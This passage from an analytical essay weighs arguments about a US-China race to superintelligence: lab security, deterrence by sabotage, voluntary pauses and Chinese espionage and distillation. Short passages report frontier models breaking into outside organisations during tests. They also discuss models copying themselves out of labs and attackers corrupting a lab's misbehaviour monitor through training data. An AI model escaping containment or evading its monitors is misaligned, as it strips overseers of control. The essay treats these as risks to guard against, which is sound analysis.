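3. A rival that sees such a project nearing completion therefore has reason to attack it before it succeeds.
4. A system able to defeat great powers would be catastrophic if people lost control of it, and progress fast enough to give a decisive advantage leaves little time to learn how to control it.
5. Even a system under control would give the few people who run it overwhelming power at home, and liberal democracy might not survive that.
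6. Each state would therefore rather that nobody built it, and will build it only if it expects the other to.

They consider three ways around the danger of war. China might not realise what was happening, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The project might stay secret, but data centres of that size are hard to hide. China might hold back from attacking because it thought it could win, but then the race would be close and there would be no time for safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make the same complaint about Aschenbrenner in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, arguing that he assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war.

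Katzke and Futerman argue that if spies can get into an American project, it will help China keep pace, and that if they can't, China may decide that force is its only option. Better security would then reduce theft but raise the risk of an attack. They also note that the strictest measures would concentrate the work in a few places, making it easier to destroy. This objection is strongest against the Project's single guarded site and much weaker against the modest improvements that Aschenbrenner wanted in 2024, because a lab that leaks more slowly does not make Beijing choose between war and defeat.

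The optimistic half of the paper depends on a piece of game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building whatever the other does, so both build. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead, in which each side wants to hold back if it expects the other to. Their printed table of payoffs seems to have two entries the wrong way round, since as it stands a state would do better to hold back even when its rival builds. With those entries swapped, it matches their description (the first number in each pair is the American payoff):

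| | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **The US builds** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If *p* is the probability that China holds back, the United States has an expected payoff of 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from building. Holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. On these numbers a treaty would need very little trust, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that its inspections could be far from perfect.

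Elsewhere in the paper, however, they give an example with much less room for error. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. Restraint would be the better choice only if it were more than 90% sure that China would hold back. Whether mild verification is enough depends on how much worse it is to be left behind than to race, and a government that believes the first premise will think it is much worse.

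The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, the main reason for racing no longer holds, and neither does much of Katzke and Futerman's argument against racing.

### The rhetoric of an AI race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, questions whether China is competing for AGI at all. His argument has five steps:

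1. A race needs at least two sides trying to win.
2. China's government wants to spread AI through its economy and has not made reaching AGI first a national goal.
3. The story that it is racing comes almost entirely from Americans, many of whom gain from it.
4. The story makes regulation look like surrender and cooperation look naive.
5. If Beijing comes to believe it too, China may start to race.

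Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that the race to AGI that does exist is between American companies, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification".

There is good evidence that companies use the story of a race with China to seek government money and oppose regulation. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on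 AI". OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times. Transformer's article is not an independent check on Ó hÉigeartaigh, because he and its author co-wrote the paper it is based on.

A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, and this motive doesn't explain Aschenbrenner's security proposals well. A company that invokes China to avoid safety tests does not want compulsory vetting, monitored staff and a possible government takeover. The lobbyists cited the rivalry with China, as he did, but left out the security measures he proposed.

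In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern thinks America could well reach AGI a year or two before China, because only America is racing. He asks what good that would do if America then stood by while China caught up. Aschenbrenner's answer is to use the lead to impose safety rules, but this requires a willingness to coerce China that he describes only in outline.

### What a defender of the essays can answer

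Aschenbrenner replies that China will recognize the importance of AGI whatever anyone writes. He expected Chinese leaders, like American ones, to notice when AI began to automate software engineering, AI revenue surged and companies built trillion-dollar clusters. China's diplomats had also begun to describe AI as a contest between states. At a UN Security Council debate, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the Chinese ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony".

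The reply is plausible for AI in general, but for superintelligence it depends on timing, because a warning two years early could matter a great deal in a three-year race. The critics also argue that American talk will provoke China, yet they say China still isn't racing after more than two years of such talk. Both claims can be true, since governments take time to change course, but for now the second is evidence that the provocation has been weaker than Hanania feared.

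A defender can also doubt that the critics' alternative is feasible. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI. Katzke and Futerman themselves think a treaty covering all AI is unlikely to succeed, because AI's military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable. They see more hope in a treaty limited to the very largest projects, but admit that these would become harder to spot if developers learned to split training between sites or to do it with far less hardware. They also note that arms treaties fail when the inspections that would build trust reveal too much. Labs guarded as heavily as Aschenbrenner wanted might be more reluctant to let inspectors in, although satellites could still see the buildings.

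The most effective reply separates security from the call to race. Hanania considered better lab security an easy gain and advised adopting it quietly, without the language of national security, in case China did turn to espionage. Futerman's concession also supports this separation, and some people who want to slow AI development see secure labs as a condition for doing so. Two legal scholars object in Lawfare that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, because others rapidly copy, distil and reverse-engineer AI advances. That objection can also support better security, since guarding the labs would block some of this copying, though not copying from publicly sold models.

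Separation creates a problem for Aschenbrenner, however. A quiet programme would have to rely on the companies, and he thought they would never accept the delay unless the government imposed it on all of them. The government would need a public reason to do that, and the obvious one is China.

### Whether China has been racing

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the Chinese government had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI. His critics more or less agreed, but they disagreed with him about what would happen next.

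**State policy.** China's fullest national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, came out more than a year after the essays. According to Transformer, it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on using AI across industry, and its most urgent concerns are the economy and an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and less dramatic than "AGI". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that most of the influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. Published plans would not reveal a secret programme, but such a programme would need a huge concentration of chips, and Transformer reports no concerted move by the government to gather computing power in one place.

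China's companies are more ambitious about AGI than its government. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build it. The government has shown some concern for secrecy. It told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons, according to a Reuters report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which is a mild version of what Aschenbrenner wanted for American researchers. But Chinese firms publish the weights of their best models with official encouragement. A state guarding a lead in a race for survival would be unlikely to allow this, but it makes sense for a country that is behind and wants to win users and goodwill. Rendall and colleagues observe that neither country has yet adopted the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race.

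**Spending.** Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Such figures exaggerate the gap, because much Chinese funding comes through the state. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) notes that Stanford's AI Index does not consider reported private investment directly comparable with state-backed finance. The state-controlled Bank of China has announced a plan worth 1 trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, for AI, but this is lending and investment across an industry rather than a crash programme to build one system. There is even less support for the claim that China spends more than the United States. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI, at a time when his company was winning defence contracts.

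When Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it and held up imports, apparently to protect the market for Huawei's chips. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would want every advanced chip it could get. Beijing's choice is therefore some of the best evidence against a Chinese sprint, because it was an action that hurt Chinese labs. It is much weaker evidence about the longer term, since a state that expects a contest in the 2030s might well accept slower AI progress now in return for chips that no foreign government can withhold.

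Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point to a state-backed AI safety association that began work in February 2025, and to Premier Li Qiang's call that year for global cooperation on safe and controllable AI. Such statements are easy to make, particularly for a country that is behind and would benefit if the leader slowed down. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that catastrophic risk has entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents, and cites the Asia Society's judgement that the government is mainly concerned with controlling information.

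This evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's description of Chinese policy up to 2026 quite well. Rendall and colleagues reached a similar view that October, writing that China does "not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The evidence does much less to settle the dispute over lab security. A government that wants AI in every factory also benefits from stolen methods, and a company that wants to build AGI has reasons to take them whether or not its government is interested. Aschenbrenner's fifth premise, that China will take what the labs fail to protect, depends on a motive for theft, and ordinary commercial rivalry provides one.

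The argument's supporters and critics had something new to debate in September 2026. After a summit between Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). By the American account, both governments agreed to the name. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

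The agreement weakens the claims that cooperation is out of reach and that talk of a race would destroy the chance of it. The agreement followed two years of such talk and a White House plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. But neither government has accepted a limit on what it may build. Katzke and Futerman's treaty would require each to let the other check its compliance, which a channel for reporting accidents does not require.

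## Securing the labs in order to slow down

Futerman opposed almost everything else in the essays, but he accepted that limits on the spread of model weights might be useful. Other people who fear the race go much further and want the labs locked down nearly as tightly as Aschenbrenner does, because they think nobody can slow AI development safely while anyone can steal the models. They argue that stolen weights escape every safeguard the lab has built and can pass from the first thief to many states and groups, and that a lab has little reason to pause if it expects its weights to be stolen.

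The case for securing the labs in order to slow down gives people who reject a race with China a reason to support the race's most expensive security measures. It also shares one of Aschenbrenner's weaker assumptions, that whoever held a protected lead would use it to work on safety.

### The non-proliferation case

A lab teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests mainly through extra training at the end, called fine-tuning. It also filters what customers type and what the model answers. If someone steals the model, the filters stay behind on the lab's servers, and the thief can train the refusals out. Lisa Thiergart, who gave the FAR.AI talk *Security*, considers this much worse than giving away expensive property.

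In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue against letting model weights spread. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI. They would let a technology with civilian and military uses spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and hold it back if it favours attackers and could cause catastrophic harm.

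They think capable AI falls into the second group in at least two fields. An engineered pathogen can spread while people are still looking for a cure. Power grids and water systems run on software that can go unpatched for years because operators can't switch the system off or the company that wrote the software has closed. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had limited expertise, released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a similar group guided by AI could do far more harm.

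On this view, partial security is worth much more than it is in Aschenbrenner's argument. If Chinese intelligence is the only thief that matters, keeping everyone else out achieves little, because one theft ends the lead. But if terrorists and small hostile states are also a worry, a lab reduces the danger with each class of attacker it shuts out. Even a theft by a leading intelligence service would not be the worst outcome, since that service wouldn't want terrorists to have the weights either and would presumably guard its copy. SL3 or SL4 would then be well worth reaching, even if SL5 is impossible.

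The biggest problem for this case is that some companies give their weights away. According to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that produces a podcast on AI risk, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, and most Chinese AI companies let anyone download their best models. A group that can't steal an American model can therefore wait and download something similar. As long as that continues, guarding American weights delays the spread of a dangerous ability by perhaps half a year. That delay is useful if people use it to fix vulnerable software, but it falls far short of how governments have kept plutonium out of terrorists' hands.

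Thiergart also wants labs to treat their own AI systems as possible insider threats, because the controls that stop a spy from stealing weights can also stop a model from copying itself out of the lab. She doesn't think any system could contain superintelligence indefinitely, but she thinks strong containment would give people time to find something better.

That sounded speculative when she gave the talk in May 2025. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all acknowledged that their models had broken into outside organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Several break-ins happened during tests of the models' hacking skills. They show that labs struggle to keep their systems inside a test, though none involved a model copying out its own weights.

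### Why a lab that can be robbed won't pause

If a rival copies a lab's weights on the first day of a six-month pause, the rival has six months to build on them while the lab is paused. People who want a slowdown therefore accept Aschenbrenner's claim that safety needs a protected lead.

The most prominent of them, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing accidents and misuse could keep up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also backed stronger protection against model theft because he thought a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States.

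A secure lab can still lose its lead to a rival that makes the same discoveries independently. Unless one company holds some crucial secret, other labs in America and perhaps China would probably build AGI within a year or so of the first. A leader that paused for that long would end up with several competitors, some with worse security than its own. To get more from the pause, it would need something besides its own security to restrain the others, such as a law, a merger, a treaty or a threat.

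### Deterrence by sabotage

Like Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that great powers would keep a promise to stop. But they think threats already restrain these powers, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side strikes first because it would be destroyed in return.

Their reasoning starts from the danger that Katzke and Futerman described, that a state has good reason to break a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the ways to do so roughly in order of severity:

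1. It spies on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. It steals model weights, or secretly spoils a training run by tampering with data or making chips fail more often.
3. It openly attacks data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons.
4. It attacks those sites physically.
5. It widens the conflict to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The secret methods are attractive because training runs are unpredictable, so a lab might blame a disappointing model on bad luck. Spying is also easy, they say, since at most companies a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough. A government that understood this would expect to lose any project that frightened its rivals, and so would not start one. They hope the result is a stalemate that postpones superintelligence.

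*Superintelligence Strategy* argues against the Manhattan Project for AGI proposed by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Guards and clearances might keep the project's methods secret, but satellites would easily find its data centre. Burying the data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could also sabotage the site during construction.

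The danger of such attacks led Katzke and Futerman to recommend a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues think the same danger can restrain both sides, provided that both recognise it. They want governments to make the steps of escalation clear to each other, to build large data centres far from cities, and to allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site used only to answer customers' questions. They also want formal understandings that neither side will fortify its AI projects. They cite as a precedent the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to retaliation.

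They therefore disagree with Aschenbrenner about how secure a lab should be. They want labs to be able to keep out terrorists, but they want any project aimed at superintelligence to remain open to sabotage by a great power. In RAND's terms that is something like SL3 or SL4, and SL5 would undermine the deterrent. It is hard to see how a lab could hold its security at that level. A weakness that lets a state sabotage a training run may also let it steal the weights, and a skilled criminal gang might find it too.

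*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is sympathetic to deterrence, which it argues would slow AI progress without permanently stopping it. But it warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles, and the stand-off would be dangerously unstable. By this reasoning, Aschenbrenner's lock-down makes a pause safer from theft but more dangerous if a rival decides to end the project by force.

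Another problem with sabotage is that the targeted AI project may not fail harmlessly. A lab can tightly restrict what leaves a data centre, but it has to let in large amounts of training data. An attacker could use that data to corrupt the system that monitors a powerful model for misbehaviour. The result might be a working model that nobody controls, which is the disaster the policy is supposed to prevent.

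Thiergart thinks the temptation to sabotage will rise steeply once AI does much of AI research, particularly if the two countries are level. Progress could then be so fast that the victim of one successful attack never catches up. If she is right, the stand-off would be least stable when it mattered most, because a government might strike first for fear of suffering such an attack itself.

### Safety and speed in a simple race

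The claim that a lead makes caution affordable has a mathematical version that is older than the essays. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

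score = *c* − *s*

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

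Suppose two teams with full enmity know each other's capability, which is 1.5 for team A and 1.0 for team B. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, and B can beat it by dropping its own safety just below 0.3. B would accept the resulting chance of success, nearly 30%, because losing is worth nothing to it. A therefore has to cut its own safety until it reaches 0.5, where B could win only with a safety level below zero. A then wins, with a 50% chance of disaster.

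The general rule for the leader, when everyone knows everyone's capability, is

leader's safety = lead ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1

Armstrong and colleagues did not include theft in their model, but it is easy to add. Suppose B steals enough of A's methods to raise its own capability to 1.4. A's lead shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, its safety level falls to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 90%. Reducing hostility also helps. At an enmity of 0.5, A's original lead would have been enough for complete safety, and the chance of disaster after the theft would be 80% rather than 90%.

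This is weaker support for securing the labs in order to slow down than it appears, because the model assumes the behaviour that is in dispute. The leader uses its whole lead on safety only because the model gives it no other use for the lead, and a narrow win is worth exactly as much as an easy one. A company that earns more the further ahead it is, or a government that wants a margin of years for military reasons, would keep some of the lead. Only the conduct of real leaders can test the assumption.

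Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result concerns what the teams know about each other. For two teams with full enmity, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | *µ* = 1 | *µ* = 2 | *µ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% | 15% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% | 30% |

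A higher *µ* means that ability counts for more than skimping on safety, which makes the race safer in every row. Knowledge makes it more dangerous. At *µ* = 2, a team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning. If it cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point. But the cut also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. This exactly cancels the gain, so the team has no reason to cut.

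A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, because it expects to lose otherwise. When both teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from those capabilities being close. Suppose they are 1.9 and 1.8. If each team knows only its own, the winner is confident enough to choose a safety level of 0.95. If each knows both, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.1, equal to its lead.

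So a spy can do harm in two ways. Stolen methods shrink the lead, and a government learns from the spy's reports how close the race is. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to keep their knowledge secret where enmity is high or ability matters a great deal, and to share more where enmity is low and ability matters little. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 1, for example, the danger is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everything is public. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that teams would need for an agreement.

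Governments should still watch each other. The model's ignorant teams are unbiased and know the true range of abilities, whereas real governments often fear the worst when they lack information, as the Americans did about the German bomb. In the model, a leader takes more care when its lead is larger. The strategy proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues also requires states to see into one another's projects, since otherwise they might attack harmless ones. Keeping methods secret protects the lead without creating these problems, but hiding a project's existence or progress is much riskier.

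The model also supports the case against proliferation. With five teams instead of two, full enmity and a *µ* of 2, the chances of disaster in the three rows become 60%, 67% and 67%. A thief with enough chips to develop a stolen AI model further effectively counts as another team. But extra teams don't always add danger. When ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability, having more teams makes a weak and desperate winner less likely.

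### Whether leaders slow down

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy that tied its precautions to the power of its models. It dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This supports half of the claim about leads, because a company that has made safety central to its reputation was unwilling to stop with a rival close behind.

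But American labs also compete with each other. Amodei put the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months, whereas the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Perfect protection against Chinese spies would not change the gap between the American companies, so a lead over China allows a slowdown only if the American labs slow down together.

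That was part of Amodei's proposal in September. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. By 2026 models were capable enough to study, and he believed that slowing down to gain "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. His essay is the best evidence that someone at the front of the race wants to use a lead for safety. But he also wrote that if democracies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. An extra year or two is more than a lead of 6 to 12 months allows, unless the lead grows or China slows down too.

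If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs might slow down too, even without an agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese labs move faster because they follow American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, buy older training materials cheaply, and adopt methods that others have tested. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new material, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

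This complicates the case for securing the labs in order to slow down. A follower that depends on the leader slows when the leader does. If a lock-down cut that follower off, the gap should grow, but the follower would then move at its own speed, so each month of delay by the leader would shorten its lead by a full month.

The Trump administration has shown no wish to use any of the US lead to slow down. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." He treated a short lead as a reason to hurry, as Aschenbrenner predicted. The remark doesn't show what Sacks would do with a longer lead. It is also hard to reconcile with his record in office, since he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad, which could shorten that lead.

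Trump went further, answering Amodei's call by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later that month he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News and the Associated Press reported. Several leading AI executives were asking for a slowdown at the time, so commercial pressure alone can't explain his refusal. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that a protected lead would be used for safety, at least if his government makes the decision. It matters most for the Project, which would leave that decision to the president.

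A larger lead might not make such people willing to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research group GovAI, describes a trip to Washington where several people said the United States should get further ahead so that it could feel comfortable slowing down. Qian asked them how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei wrote that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible". Qian thinks the demand for a bigger lead comes largely from anxiety, because people treat China's ambitions as achievements and keep finding new reasons to feel behind. If so, each improvement in security would lead to demands for another, and the slowdown would never come.

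Companies with leads of months have nevertheless slowed down on their own. OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September over safety concerns. On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's stock-market debut, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect its weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

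These decisions count against the strictest version of Aschenbrenner's argument, in which a lead of only a month or two leaves no margin for safety, but they don't show that a lab would give up much. Amodei acknowledged that smaller internal research was continuing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and favours a much longer slowdown, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thought his model slightly understated the effect.

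Amodei's proposed waiting period could matter more. A company that finished a much more capable model would be barred from using it to help build the next one for 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimated that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day version. If it kept to that throughout the period of rapid progress, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These estimates are medians of wide ranges and depend on the group's model of an intelligence explosion.

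Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also objects to Anthropic's reason for staying in front, which is that a leading company can move its competitors towards safer practices. He argues that staying in front also leads competitors to develop AI faster, and that a company can set a good example from second place.

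Lifland doesn't think the United States could protect a lead long enough to make superintelligence safe. He expects that work to take many years of slower progress, which would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research now, partly to show Beijing that the offer of an agreement was serious. He would resume development only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

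## Whether China has kept up by stealing

Amodei's slowdown and Aschenbrenner's lock-down both assume that better-guarded American labs would leave Chinese labs further behind. That holds only if Chinese labs rely on what American labs fail to guard. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner called the failure to protect algorithmic secrets "probably the most likely way" for China to stay competitive, and predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI between June 2025 and June 2026.

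He named no single breakthrough, but he meant the methods that would come after simply learning to predict text: reinforcement learning, self-play of the kind that trained AlphaGo, and training on text generated by other models. So his prediction holds only if Chinese labs had these methods by mid-2026 and got them from inside American labs. They clearly have the methods. There is little evidence that they took them from inside the labs, but a good deal that they copied the answers of American models.

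### The engineer from Google

Linwei Ding, the engineer whose indictment Aschenbrenner cited in 2024, is the best-documented insider. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his own account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and then founded his own, Zhisuan. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document: "We just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while he was promoting the company in China, he had an intern use his Google badge so he would seem to be at the office.

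In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding, while copying the files, intended to help the Chinese government or knew that he would. The clearest sign of such intent in the Justice Department's account is Ding's application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. He applied in late 2023, months after the copying had stopped.

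On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too light. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction.

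The case supports Aschenbrenner's claim that insiders can steal easily. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding "went on a marketing spree" with the technology he had allegedly taken, and that other thieves behave similarly but less blatantly. Even so, 22 months passed between Ding's first upload and his indictment. A more discreet employee might never have been noticed.

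The Ding case is much weaker evidence that China keeps up by stealing. Ding took designs for Google's AI chips and network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. These would help someone build a data centre, but they wouldn't tell a Chinese lab how to train a better model once the lab had run out of text to train on. He also took them more than a year before Aschenbrenner wrote about the next generation of methods. At the trial his lawyers argued that many of Google's employees and contractors could see the documents, and that nobody had shown any commercial use of them, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury convicted him, but the conviction doesn't show that a Chinese company ever built anything with the secrets.

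### Spies on the payroll

In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, told the podcaster Patrick Bet-David that Chinese spies were already inside both companies. Asked how sure he was, he said 90%. NDTV's report on the interview, *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, gives no evidence for the claim beyond his experience of the two labs and his complaint that they barely vet their staff.

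Coxon knows the labs far better than most people who make this claim. But someone can reach 90% without knowing of a single spy. Suppose a company employs 2,300 people, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting to Chinese intelligence. The chance that at least one of them does is then about 90%. The result depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which is invented for this example, and nobody outside an intelligence service could estimate the real figure well. Coxon also has a policy to promote, since he wants compulsory background checks and perhaps limits on hiring foreign nationals.

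Even if he is right, a spy at a lab would still need to gain access to something valuable, get it out, and pass it to a Chinese lab able to use it. Aschenbrenner estimates that only dozens of people at a lab need the details of a breakthrough, but with little separation between teams, a spy elsewhere in the company might still learn them. This is a good reason to restrict access, even without knowing whether the spies exist.

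### Stolen weights

Very few thefts of model weights are publicly known. The weights leaked from Meta in 2023 were available to everyone, and the thefts that lab employees described to Harris and Harris are not tied to any named model.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba* mentions that the White House suspects China has already had access to Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking abilities. Access could mean only using the model through someone's account, which would give China its answers but not its weights.

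A stolen model would be easier to hide than a stolen chip design, provided the thief kept it private. A thief who published it or sold access to it would take a large risk, because the original lab could compare the two models and recognize its own. Most Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, so those models are unlikely to be simply American ones under another name. An intelligence service or an army could run a stolen model privately for years without anyone outside noticing. That would be a serious loss, but it wouldn't explain the progress of Chinese companies.

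### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Senate in April that the practice is "not inherently nefarious". Google makes its cheap Flash models by distilling its larger ones, and academics commonly distil commercial models in their research. American companies object when competitors distil their models without permission and on a huge scale.

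Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how Chinese labs distil Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a lab buys it from a middleman who runs thousands of fraudulent accounts. One such network had more than 20,000 accounts at a time, mixed distillers' traffic with unrelated customers' requests, and replaced each account that Anthropic closed. The lab sends large numbers of prompts about the skill it wants its model to learn and records the replies. It then trains its model on those replies, or uses Claude to write thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

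That February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies. In June it also accused Alibaba, in a letter to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* quotes the letter.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grades for other answers, and politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
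| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, and the use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering and long tasks |

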